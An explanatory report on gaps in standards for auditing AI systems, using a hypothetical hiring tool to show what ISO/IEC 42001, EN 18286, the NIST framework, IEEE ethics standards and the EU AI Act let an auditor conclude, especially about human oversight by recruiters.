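# Gaps in the standards for auditing AI systems, including human oversight

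## What an AI audit is and how standards support it

An AI audit is a systematic, independent examination of an AI system, or of an organisation that makes or uses one. It compares evidence with stated criteria and reports the result. Auditing is much older than AI. In 1844 the British Parliament began to require company directors to show investors audited accounts, and safety audits later spread through factories, aviation and food production. Researchers started to speak of auditing algorithms in the 2010s. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that the US justice system used to estimate whether defendants would offend again, and found it biased against defendants of colour. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists that investigation among the events that led to wider demand for AI audits.

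An auditor needs criteria to compare the evidence with. Laws provide some of these, usually in broad terms, and standards are meant to provide the detail. A standard is a document in which a committee of experts and interested parties sets common terms, requirements or methods so that different people can do the same job in the same way. Where no law or standard covers a point, the auditor must either leave it out or make up a criterion. The criteria and measures an audit uses therefore limit how complete it can be.

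### The four parts of an audit

A hypothetical company sells a hiring tool to a large employer. The tool scores 10,000 job applications a month and recommends which applicants to reject. A recruiter at the employer sees each recommendation and confirms or overrides it. Under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, the company is the provider because it places the tool on the market under its own name, and the employer is the deployer because it uses the tool under its own authority. The Act treats such hiring tools as high-risk AI systems, to which its main technical requirements apply. One of those requirements is human oversight, which means that people monitor an AI system, understand its outputs, and can disregard, reverse or stop them. In this example, the recruiter is supposed to provide that oversight.

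Any audit of this tool has an object, a criterion, evidence and a finding. The object is what the auditor examines, such as the employer's use of the tool during March. The criterion is the requirement the auditor compares the evidence with, such as a rule that the recruiter must open an application before confirming its rejection. Evidence is relevant information that someone else could check, such as log entries showing when the recruiter opened each application. The finding is whether the evidence shows conformity or nonconformity with the criterion. These terms follow *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), a guidance document from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). An auditor may reach dozens of findings before drawing an overall conclusion from them.

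ISO also says that auditors need common principles so that, working independently of one another, they "reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances". This is hard to achieve when a criterion is open to interpretation. Suppose the recruiter had to "meaningfully review" every recommendation. One auditor might accept an opened file as a review, while another might require written reasons. They could then read the same log and report opposite findings without either making a mistake.

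It helps to have a sharper criterion, such as requiring the recruiter to open the application before rejecting it in at least 95% of rejections. Chance can still affect the result, because auditors have limited time and usually work from samples. If the recruiter opened only 93% of the files, the employer should fail, but an auditor who draws 100 files at random will find at least 95 of them opened, and pass the employer, about 29% of the time. With 400 files, the employer would pass roughly 7% of the time. A second auditor can therefore expect to repeat the finding only if the criterion fixes the measure, the threshold and the sample size. The first auditor must also have recorded which version of the tool was running, because the provider may update the model between audits.

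### Who audits, and what they look at

Auditors sort audits by who carries them out. In an internal audit, the provider's own staff, or people acting for them, check its work. In a customer audit, which ISO calls a second-party audit, the employer examines the provider before buying or renewing the tool. A third-party audit is done by an outside organisation, such as a certification company or a public authority. Internal auditors usually have the easiest access to code and data, but Verma and colleagues point out that outsiders give internal audits little credence, partly because organisations run them so differently and seldom share the results. If outside auditors arrive only after the employer has begun to use the tool, applicants may already have lost jobs because of an undetected fault.

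The choice of audit object matters at least as much, but people who announce that a system "passed an audit" often don't say what was audited. An audit of the organisation examines the provider's processes, such as whether it has a procedure for complaints from applicants and follows it. In an audit of the model, testers feed applications to the scoring model alone and measure its errors. An audit of the deployed system also covers everything around the model, including the application form, the employer's cut-off score, the recruiter's screen and how the recruiter uses it. A good result for one object does not carry over to another. For example, a test of the model alone may show that it scores applicants accurately, but it cannot detect that the screen shows a red "reject" label before the recruiter has read any of the application.

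In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) compare AI auditing with auditing in the aerospace industry. Aerospace auditors are external, follow a traceable process under a standard or certification framework, and test at the level of the requirement, so a requirement on the whole aircraft needs a test of the whole aircraft. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after the company had updated the control software without adequate review and had not trained pilots for the errors it could produce. Examining each component separately would have been a poor way to find this combination of software and training problems.

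AI auditing mostly examines components rather than whole systems. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and 3% target the full system. For their own review, they screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that made system integration central to the audit, seven of them about hiring. Nearly two thirds of the 58 proposed an approach rather than applying an existing one. The search ended in November 2024 and excluded ISO's standards, so these figures describe published research better than audit firms' work for clients. To check the hiring tool against a requirement about the recruiter, an auditor needs evidence about the recruiter, but most of the available measures produce evidence about the model.

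### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. Validation means checking, with evidence, that a system serves its intended purpose in its intended setting, which it can fail to do even when it meets its specification.

Suppose the provider's specification requires the hiring tool to score each application within two seconds, ignore names and dates of birth, and agree with the employer's past recruiters at least 90% of the time on a set of old applications that the developers kept aside. The tool passes verification if testers find that scoring takes under a second, that names and dates of birth never reach the model, and that agreement is 92%.

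The employer, however, bought the tool to find people who would do the job well. Its past recruiters usually rejected applicants with gaps in their employment history, and the model learned to do the same. When the employer later compares the tool's scores with the performance of staff it had hired anyway, people with gaps turn out to work as well as everyone else, though the tool had scored them far lower. The tool therefore fails validation for its intended purpose. Improving its score on the specification, by raising agreement with the old recruiters from 92% to 99%, would have made it copy their habit more closely.

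The measure itself therefore needs validation too. "Agreement with past recruiters" was easy to compute and any second auditor could have repeated the calculation, but it did not track what the employer cared about. If the provider's specification is the auditor's only criterion, the audit can verify the tool and go no further. (Machine-learning developers also speak of "validation data", meaning examples they use to compare versions of a model during development. That is a much narrower matter, and a model can do well on such data and still be unfit for its job.)

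### What different standards can do for an auditor

Standards serve different purposes, and a standard's purpose determines what an auditor can conclude from it. The middle column of this table illustrates each type of standard with invented sentences.

| What the standard does | A sentence it might contain | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Defines terms | "An override is a decision by a person that departs from the system's recommendation." | Nothing yet, but two auditors will count the same events |
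| Sets requirements for organisations | "The provider shall investigate every applicant's complaint within 30 days." | Whether the provider runs its processes as it must |
| Sets requirements for products | "The tool shall let the recruiter reverse a rejection before the applicant hears of it." | Whether this tool has the feature or reaches the required level |
| Specifies test methods | "Testers shall insert 200 wrong recommendations and count how many the recruiter overrides." | A number, which still needs a threshold |
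| Sets requirements for auditors | "The auditor shall not have advised the provider in the past two years." | Whether the audit itself meets the rules |

A management system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes. This type of standard appeals to auditors because procedures and records are easy to inspect. It can also do good, because a provider that investigates complaints will find some of its own errors. But a provider could investigate every complaint on time and still sell a tool that rejects good applicants. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes a European standard of this type, which covers quality management at organisations that provide AI systems. Finding that a provider meets this standard gives an auditor direct evidence about the provider but only indirect evidence about its tool.

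Documents also differ in whether they require something or only recommend it. Standards committees use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. If a document states only that providers *should* test their tool with real recruiters, an auditor can note that a provider skipped the test and advise against skipping it, but cannot issue a verdict of nonconformity on that basis. Some documents neither require nor recommend anything. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes one such document, a draft technical report that will only explain how the European AI standards fit together.

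A recommendation can become an audit criterion if someone makes it binding. The employer could require the provider, by contract, to follow a certain guide, and ISO counts contractual obligations and an organisation's own policies among possible audit criteria. But if the wording is vague, the criterion is easy to meet even when it is binding. If "should consider the needs of recruiters" becomes "must consider the needs of recruiters", nearly any provider can show that it considered them. Requirements can have the same weakness. "The provider shall ensure effective oversight" binds the provider but leaves each auditor to decide what counts as effective. For a second auditor to reach the same verdict, the criterion has to be binding and someone has to have decided how to measure it.

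Auditing's own rules have a gap of this kind. ISO's auditing guidelines provide only guidance, and ISO refers certification companies to ISO/IEC 17021-1 for requirements. Both documents concern management systems. ISO allows auditors to apply the guidelines to other kinds of audit if they give special thought to the competence they need. Those other kinds include audits of a scoring model, or of a recruiter working with one.

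### Harmonised standards in the European Union

Since 1985, according to the European Ombudsman, legislators have set only "essential requirements" in EU product law and left technical details to European standards. The AI Act follows this pattern.

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has requested and then referenced in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission first asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on named subjects. For the AI Act it named ten, including human oversight. A joint committee of the two bodies, JTC 21, drafts the standards, and Commission officials attend as observers. After a standard is published, the Commission checks whether it fits the Act. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, and an annex maps the standard's clauses to the legal requirements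 they cover. The general rules for this procedure are in a 2012 regulation that the Commission has proposed to replace (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

A provider that follows a harmonised standard gains a legal presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat the requirements the standard covers as met unless they can show otherwise. If there were a harmonised standard on human oversight and the hiring tool's provider had followed it, an authority that suspected recruiters could not in practice override the tool would have to prove this. Without such a standard, the provider has to persuade the authority that recruiters can override it.

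Under Article 40 of the Act, the presumption of conformity reaches only as far as the standard covers the legal requirements. The quality management standard EN 18286 took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. A provider who follows it gains no presumption about the tool's accuracy or the recruiter's ability to overrule it. The presumption determines who bears the burden of proof. It does not prove that the tool works, and an authority with good evidence can still overturn it.

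According to the Commission's page on AI standards, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, using harmonised standards is voluntary and providers may choose another framework. A provider that does so must still show by other means that its tool meets the Act. The auditor must then judge the provider's own method against a broadly worded legal text, and this is where two auditors are most likely to disagree.

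These duties apply to the hiring tool from 2 December 2027. EU legislators postponed the original date of 2 August 2026 in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing the late arrival of standards as one reason.

### What an auditor would ask about the hiring tool

An auditor who took on the hiring tool would have to put at least these questions:

- Is the object the scoring model, the tool as this employer has set it up, or the employer's whole way of choosing staff?
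- Which requirements bind the provider, which bind the employer, and which of them come with a measure and a threshold?
- Does the recruiter have the time, the information and the authority to override a recommendation?
- When the tool is wrong, how often does the recruiter notice, and how often does the recruiter override it when it was right?
- What do the logs record about each application, who keeps them, and may the auditor see them?
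- Which suitable applicants does the tool recommend for rejection, and do some groups of people bear more of those errors than others?
- Did the tool's recommendation cause a given rejection, or would the recruiter have turned the applicant down anyway?
- Who may carry out the audit, who pays for it, and who has to act on a bad finding?
- What evidence is there that a high score goes with good work in this job, at this employer?
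- After the provider updates the model, or a different kind of applicant starts to apply, which tests does somebody have to run again?

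## What existing technical, ethical and organisational standards cover

An auditor of the hiring tool would have many standards to consult. By July 2026, the joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more. The European committee, JTC 21, had published 18 and was working on 35. Both counts come from *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet on Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official quality portal.

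Some of these documents cover how an organisation runs its AI work. Others are technical and cover data, models or software, and a smaller number cover ethics. Many could help an auditor with part of the job, but few set a requirement that the tool itself could pass or fail.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificate

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard for AI, in December 2023. It applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI systems, so the provider of a hiring tool and the employer using it could both follow it. An organisation that follows the standard must adopt an AI policy, give people responsibility for carrying it out, assess risks and decide how to treat them. It must also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society, audit itself, and correct what goes wrong.

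An annex lists 38 controls, which are specific measures such as keeping event logs or recording where data came from. An organisation can omit some of them. Its "statement of applicability" lists the controls it uses and explains why it omitted the rest.

If a provider has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the auditor can conclude that an outside certification company examined the provider's management system and found that it met the standard. The provider therefore very probably has a process for assessing risks, somebody in charge of it, and records of past problems. This is useful because a provider without any of these would be unlikely to notice a fault in its tool.

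The auditor should then read the certificate's scope, which might cover "development of customer service chatbots" and leave out the hiring tool. Even if the scope includes the tool, the certification company will have checked only a sample of the provider's files, and that sample may not have included the tool's files. The auditor should also check the certificate's date. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter check each year, so the provider could replace the scoring model in June and keep a certificate from January.

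The certificate is least helpful for judging how well the tool works. One control requires the provider to define how it will verify and validate its system and which criteria it will use, but the provider chooses those criteria. Suppose the provider allows the tool to recommend rejecting up to 20% of suitable applicants and measures 19% in a test, while a competitor sets its limit at 5% and measures 4%. If 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants each month could do the job well, the provider's tool would recommend rejecting 380 of them and the competitor's tool 80, yet both companies could hold the same certificate.

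The certificate also does not cover the recruiter, who works for the employer. The employer could seek its own certificate, which would show that it has a process for using AI responsibly. The auditor would still need a test to find out how often the recruiter notices a wrong recommendation. The statement of applicability and the test records are probably the most valuable things the auditor can get from a certified provider, because they contain the criteria the provider chose and the results it obtained.

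### Why the Commission asked for a different standard

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains why existing international standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 would not be enough for providers to follow under the AI Act. These standards mostly protect the aims of organisations that use AI, while the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. They also focus on organisations, while the Act regulates products.

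ISO 31000 and the AI Act differ over whom to protect, starting with how they define risk. ISO 31000, ISO's general guide to risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and an organisation that applies it starts from its own objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Most of the 380 suitable applicants will never learn that the tool was wrong about them, so few will complain or sue. The provider could therefore honestly record this as a minor risk to its business, even though it is a serious risk under the Act's definition whether or not anyone complains.

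A procedure for testing new versions of the tool does not show that the current version passed a test. The JRC researchers wanted the European standards to cover a product from its first design through monitoring and updates once it is in use.

The criticism about people's interests is slightly unfair to ISO/IEC 42001, which does require organisations to assess effects on individuals and society. However, the organisation uses the results in a risk assessment built around its own objectives for AI, and it decides what level of risk to accept. The JRC researchers also thought some of the standard's clauses were worth reusing.

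They were not writing as official representatives of the Commission, but the Commission gives much the same reason for requesting a new standard. It considers ISO/IEC 42001 helpful for setting up an AI management system, but finds that its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reports that JTC 21 also declined to develop two key standards for the Act jointly with ISO and IEC.

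### EN 18286

CEN and CENELEC adopted a new standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers providers in any sector, but not an employer that only uses a hiring tool.

The two bodies sent out a draft of the standard, *prEN 18286* (2025), for comment, and the final text may differ in places. In the draft, "quality" means compliance with the AI Act's requirements for providers. *prEN 18286* contrasts this with ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, in which quality also includes what customers expect. The provider needs a strategy for complying with the Act, and procedures for design, testing, data, suppliers and changes to the system. After the sale, it has to monitor the system and report serious incidents. One annex describes how to consult people about fundamental rights, and another matches the clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a provider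 already certified to that standard can see which parts of the work it has done.

The draft deals with the JRC's criticism about people's interests fairly well. It explicitly requires providers to address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a provider cannot meet these requirements by showing that the risk to its own business is small.

The criticism about products is harder to meet with a quality management standard. Three features of the draft leave questions about the hiring tool open:

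- The provider sets its own quality objectives, which have to be measurable and aim at consistently meeting the Act's requirements. The draft defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. For a requirement as broad as "an appropriate level of accuracy", which is the Act's wording, a provider with modest plans can be fully effective.
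- The draft has no normative references, meaning that it does not make any other standard's requirements part of its own. An annex explains how it relates to the planned standards on other subjects, but the annex is only informative. A provider could meet the draft's requirements without following a standard on human oversight or accuracy.
- It has a clause on verification and validation, and defines validation as verification where the specified requirements are adequate for the intended purpose. That is a good definition, but it does not contain a way to decide whether a measure such as "agreement with past recruiters" is adequate.

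Meeting EN 18286 is better evidence than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because EN 18286 requires the provider to organise its processes around the Act's requirements. The auditor should also read the annex that maps the standard's clauses to the Act before relying on any presumption of conformity. The European Commission's 2025 request to the standards bodies describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, but the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17.

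### The NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary, and any organisation that designs, develops or uses AI can use it. Its four functions are "govern", which covers policies and responsibilities; "map", which covers the system's context and possible effects; "measure", which covers testing the system; and "manage", which covers the response to the risks found. NIST divides these functions into 72 subcategories, each describing an outcome.

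One of these outcomes is that the organisation has measured the system's performance under conditions similar to those it will be used in. Another is that it has defined, assessed and documented its processes for human oversight. The first is close to validation, and an auditor who applied it to the hiring tool would ask for results from this employer's applicants instead of the developers' old test set.

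NIST does not certify anyone against the framework and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. A provider that says it follows the framework may therefore have worked through all 72 outcomes with real tests, or may only have arranged its policy documents under the framework's four headings. An employer that wants to audit its provider against the framework should first choose the outcomes that matter, write them into the contract as requirements, and set a measure and a threshold for each.

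### Technical standards

Technical documents deal more directly with the tool. The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers the quality of data for machine learning. One part defines measures, and others set requirements or give guidance for managing data. Completeness is one of the simpler measures. If 8% of the past applications used to train the hiring tool lack an end date for the applicant's last job, that field is 92% complete. A second auditor who repeats the calculation should get the same number, but the organisation decides whether 92% is enough.

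The training data could also be 100% complete and still reflect past recruiters' habit of rejecting people with career gaps. The JRC researchers wanted European standards to link data measures to the risks the provider has identified. For the hiring tool, the provider would have to explain why its data measures could detect a bias against people with career gaps, and produce evidence that they do. In the researchers' view, existing ISO/IEC work does not require this.

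The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, which means how well they keep working when their inputs change. Its second part describes how to use formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about every input within a chosen range. Write *f(x)* for the tool's score for application *x*, *c* for the employer's cut-off and ε for the largest change that the tester allows. If *x* scores above the cut-off, the tester tries to prove that

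*f(x′) ≥ c for every x′ with |x′ − x| ≤ ε.*

Suppose an applicant scores 62, the cut-off is 60, and the tester lets the stated length of work experience vary by three months either way. If the lowest score the tool could give in that range is 61.2, no such change would lead to a rejection. If the lowest is 59.4, an applicant who rounded down their experience could lose the recommendation. Proving the lowest score is stronger evidence than testing a few hundred altered applications, because the proof covers every case in the range. But the tester chose the three-month range and would have to choose a range for every other field in the form. The proof also covers only small changes to an application, so a model that consistently scores people with career gaps too low could pass.

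ISO/IEC 25059, part of a larger family of software quality standards, describes the qualities of an AI system that its developers and buyers may want to evaluate. The 2023 edition adds several qualities to the usual software list, including robustness, transparency and user controllability, which is whether a user can intervene in the system's operation in time. Auditors can use the standard as a checklist and a shared vocabulary. It does not set a minimum level of controllability that the recruiter's screen must reach. In July 2026, Portail Qualité listed a new edition as under development.

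The gaps are larger for recent kinds of AI. If the hiring tool used a large language model to summarise each CV for the recruiter, the auditor would need a way to check those summaries for invented or missing facts. The JRC researchers wrote in 2024 that existing international standards did not address many modern systems, such as those based on generative AI. In July 2026 the ISO/IEC committee was still working on documents about the output quality and risks of generative AI, the evaluation of language systems, and a series about testing AI.

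A provider that conforms to a technical standard has measured its tool by an agreed method. Others can then check the provider's work and compare two tools, or two versions of one tool, but judging the result still requires a threshold.

### Ethical standards

The best-known ethical standards come from IEEE, an international association of engineers. IEEE 7000, published in 2021, sets out a process for organisations and their project teams to consider ethical values while designing a system. ISO and IEC adopted it the following year. The team studies where people will use the system, asks those affected which values matter to them, ranks these values and turns them into requirements. It then designs the system to meet the requirements and records its reasoning.

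Applicants might tell the hiring tool's team that they care most about being judged on their whole working life. The team could then require that a career gap alone lower a score by no more than one point out of 100. An auditor could test that, so the standard can produce the kind of precise criterion that other documents lack. But another team might listen to the same applicants, rank speed above fairness and write no requirement about gaps. If it followed the process and recorded its reasons, it would also conform. The standard gives no specific instructions for designing fair or private algorithms.

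Other standards in the series have narrower subjects. IEEE 7003, on algorithmic bias, covers how developers should look for bias, decide which groups of people to consider, and document what they did. IEEE 7001 sets levels of transparency for different groups, such as users and accident investigators, which makes it unusually easy to test a system against the standard. IEEE 7010, on assessing how a system affects people's well-being, is only a recommended practice.

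ISO and IEC documents on ethics are mostly guidance. In 2022 they published an overview of ethical and societal concerns as a technical report, which sets no requirements. Their fuller guidance, ISO/IEC 22443, was still a draft in July 2026. The European committee has published EN 18274, which sets competence requirements for professional AI ethicists. An auditor could use it to check whether the person who advised the provider on ethics was qualified, but not whether the provider followed the advice.

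With both the ethical and the organisational documents, an auditor can check that people followed a process but often cannot check the outcome. This is easier to defend for values, because an international committee has no obvious authority to decide how an employer in Lisbon should weigh privacy against accuracy. But "developed in line with IEEE 7000" describes how the team worked, so a buyer should ask to see the requirements the team produced.

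### How researchers have looked for gaps

Researchers at the JRC began comparing standards with the AI Act before it became law. In *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan*, Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023) assessed how far each of the standards that JTC 21 was then considering covered the Act's requirements. They found that the international standards already covered the requirements in part, and that planned European standards would address many of the gaps.

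Such a comparison depends on expert judgement, because a clause can mention human oversight without requiring a provider to do anything. The researchers were also working from a proposed law and a preliminary list of standards. Their later brief, which criticises international standards, has the same lead author and draws on the earlier work, so the two publications do not independently confirm each other. Their main finding still seems sound, since anyone can check it by comparing the definitions of risk. Their optimism that European standards would fill the gaps now looks less justified, because most of those standards are still drafts more than three years later.

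*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) attempts to quantify the security gaps in three documents: the NIST framework, a toolkit on AI and data protection from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, a European self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. Between May 2023 and May 2024, five researchers read the documents line by line, looking for any recommendation that could weaken security if followed as written. They dropped the issues on which they could not agree, and four industry experts then checked the findings.

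An analysis of the NIST framework, the ICO toolkit and ALTAI found 136 concerns. A typical one was an under-defined process, where a document calls for something without enough detail to do it securely. The analysis calculated that the NIST framework left 69.23% of the identified risks unaddressed and that the ICO toolkit left 80% of its high-risk concerns unresolved. ALTAI scored worst on the analysis's index of exposure to attacks, at 0.51.

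The researchers largely agreed on which passages were a concern, scoring between 0.84 and 0.90 for the three documents on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The rankings need more caution because they also depend on ratings of each concern's likelihood, from 1 to 5, and severity, from 1 to 4. The researchers settled differences in these ratings by discussion. The agreement scores cover only whether a concern was present, so they do not show that another team would give it the same ratings.

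A small disagreement can change these scores a lot, because two such ratings are usually multiplied. If one person rates a vague instruction about outside suppliers "occasional" (3) and "moderate" (2), its score is 6. A colleague who rates it one step higher on each scale doubles the score to 12. The decimal places also imply more precision than the method can deliver. A simple count of at most 136 concerns can only produce 69.23% if it is 9 out of 13 or an equivalent fraction, such as 18 out of 26.

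The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the documents, as the researchers partly acknowledge. The ICO wrote its toolkit to protect personal data, and ALTAI was meant to promote trustworthy AI. The study is aimed at organisations that use such documents as if they were security standards. An earlier study that inspired the method found 148 issues in three ordinary digital compliance standards, so a large number of concerns is not unique to AI. The count of 136 is good evidence that vague instructions are common in these documents, but the study is much weaker evidence about which of the three is the least secure.

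### Coverage of the AI Act in late 2026

The table below lists the ten subjects on which the Commission requested standards, alongside the documents an auditor could obtain. The status of the drafts comes from Portail Qualité's July list and from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated on 21 October 2026. On that date, EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard for the Act, and the others were still in development.

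| Requirement | Published document | Requirements or guidance | Applies to | Test method or threshold | European standard in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance | Organisation | Neither | prEN 18228, draft |
| Data quality and governance (Article 10) | ISO/IEC 5259 series | Both, depending on the part | Organisation and its data | Measures, no thresholds | prEN 18284 and, for bias, prEN 18283, drafts |
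| Logging (Article 12) | None on AI logging specifically; ISO/IEC 24970 in draft | – | – | – | prEN 18229-1, draft |
| Transparency (Article 13) | ISO/IEC 12792; IEEE 7001 | A taxonomy; requirements | System | Graded levels in IEEE 7001 | prEN 18229-2, draft |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | None specifically on oversight; ISO/IEC 42105, guidance, in draft | – | – | – | prEN 18229-3, draft |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Rules for measuring | Model | Method for classification, no threshold | prEN 18281, for computer vision only, draft |
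| Robustness (Article 15) | ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Rules for assessing | Neural network | Method, no threshold | In development; no separate draft on the July list |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | ISO/IEC 27001 | Requirements | Organisation | Neither for attacks on models | prEN 18282, draft |
| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286 | Requirements | Provider | Neither for the system's performance | Published, and harmonised since October |
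| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | CEN/CLC/TR 17894 | Review of methods | Assessment process | Neither | prEN 18285, draft |

The July list names only 17 of the European committee's 35 projects, so a general draft on accuracy or robustness may exist under another title. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), in the last row, reviews existing methods for assessing AI and looks for gaps in them. It could help an auditor plan an assessment.

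Some of the drafts may become standards faster than usual. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft can skip the formal vote if its public enquiry has a positive outcome. The committee then deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version. CEN and CENELEC call this measure exceptional and temporary. It could give auditors standards sooner, but with known faults in the first editions, so an audit report should state which edition the auditor used.

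An auditor of the hiring tool could use the published documents to examine the provider's management and to measure some properties of the tool's data and model. For human oversight, the auditor would have only the Act's broad wording and a few general clauses in organisational documents, and so would have to improvise most when assessing the recruiter's part in the decision.

Finishing the drafts will help, but it probably won't supply the missing thresholds. The JRC researchers thought general standards might not be able to set an accuracy threshold for every high-risk system or prescribe every oversight measure. They expected the standards to tell providers how to choose measures and thresholds, and what evidence they need to justify their choices. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) gives some technical reasons why AI is hard to standardise.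 AI systems can behave randomly, they depend on their data, and methods for evaluating them are immature.

Under standards like these, the provider that allowed its tool to recommend rejecting 20% of suitable applicants would have to justify that figure with evidence. The auditor would then judge the justification, perhaps by asking what error rate recruiters had without the tool and what trade-offs a lower limit would involve. This is better than comparing the result only with the provider's own target. Without a more specific standard for hiring tools, however, two competent auditors could still disagree about whether 20% was acceptable.

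## What the law requires of human oversight and what standards supply

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to suitable people. For the hiring tool, the provider has to build a screen where the recruiter can overrule a recommendation, and the employer has to choose a recruiter who is able and allowed to do so.

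The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the wording of Article 14, as a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke shows (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The amendments postponed the duties for hiring tools to December 2027, so until then an auditor can apply Article 14 to such a tool only if the provider volunteers or a contract requires it.

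### What the provider must make possible

Under Article 14, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
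- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in the system's operation, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

To check whether recruiters understand the tool, an auditor can start with the instructions for use, which Article 13 requires to state the tool's accuracy, any known circumstances that could lower it and, when appropriate, how the tool performs for particular groups. Good instructions don't show that anyone has understood them, so the auditor could also give recruiters 20 old applications and ask which of the tool's scores they would distrust. Recruiters who don't pick out the applicants with career gaps have missed the tool's most important limitation. Monitoring requires different evidence. A recruiter who sees one application at a time is unlikely to notice that the share of rejections has risen from 60% to 75% since the last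 update, so somebody needs a screen that shows totals.

Article 14 requires the provider to enable the recruiter to remain aware of automation bias, but it does not limit how strong the bias may be. A warning on the login page might arguably be enough. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), who analysed the legal implications of this duty, describe the difficulty of enforcing it and argue that the Act's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. A red "reject" label or a manager who complains about slow work can sway even a recruiter who knows about automation bias. To judge more than awareness, the auditor needs a measurement of the bias's effect, such as how often recruiters accept wrong recommendations.

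Whether recruiters interpret the score correctly is easier to check. A score of 62 could mean that the applicant has a 62% chance of doing the job well, or that the applicant scored higher than 62% of the others. The auditor can ask ten recruiters which it means. If four of them get it wrong, the provider should probably change how the screen presents the score.

The auditor can test the override function in an afternoon by trying it on several applications. It takes longer to find out whether recruiters have the authority to use it. For example, the employer might require a written justification for every override but let recruiters confirm the system's rejections with one click. Recruiters would then learn to avoid overrides even though the function works. The auditor should therefore read the employer's internal rules and talk to recruiters who override often.

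Along with a stop button, the tool needs a rule for applications still in the queue. If somebody stops it with 3,000 applications waiting, those applications should be held for a person to review, not automatically rejected when the deadline passes. The auditor can check this by stopping a test copy and seeing what happens to the queue.

### The two-person check

Article 14 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

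This is the most precise criterion in Article 14, because an auditor can count the people, and Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify them. The requirement that they check matches "separately" is harder to audit but matters a great deal. If each reviewer accepts 10% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will accept 1% of them. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the figure stays at 10%, although the log shows two names in both cases. An auditor would need to know what the second reviewer could see and how often the two disagreed.

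The rule also has a large exception for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. The auditor of a police system must first find out whether such a law exists.

### What the employer must staff

Article 26, as adopted in 2024, requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The employer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the tool, and suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk within the meaning of the Act. The employer may decide how to organise its own staff and resources to carry out the oversight measures the provider has specified.

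Article 26 does not specify how much time an overseer should have. If one recruiter handles all 10,000 applications in a month of 160 working hours, they have about 58 seconds for each, with no breaks. An auditor would have to argue that "necessary support" includes enough time, and then decide how much is enough.

Article 14 allows the provider to build oversight measures into the tool, specify measures for the employer to carry out, or do both. The provider could state in its instructions that recruiters need four minutes per application. The employer would then need about 667 hours a month, or slightly more than four full-time recruiters. If the employer assigned only one, the auditor would have a clear finding against it.

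But a provider could also use such instructions to shift a problem to its customers, even if it knows that most of them assign one recruiter and that nobody follows the four-minute rule. Article 9 requires the provider to consider the training it can expect of the deployer and the context in which the deployer will presumably use the system. Article 14 also refers to risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". So the provider arguably cannot rely on an instruction it expects customers to ignore. An auditor should compare the instructions with what the provider knows about actual use, which may require access to both companies.

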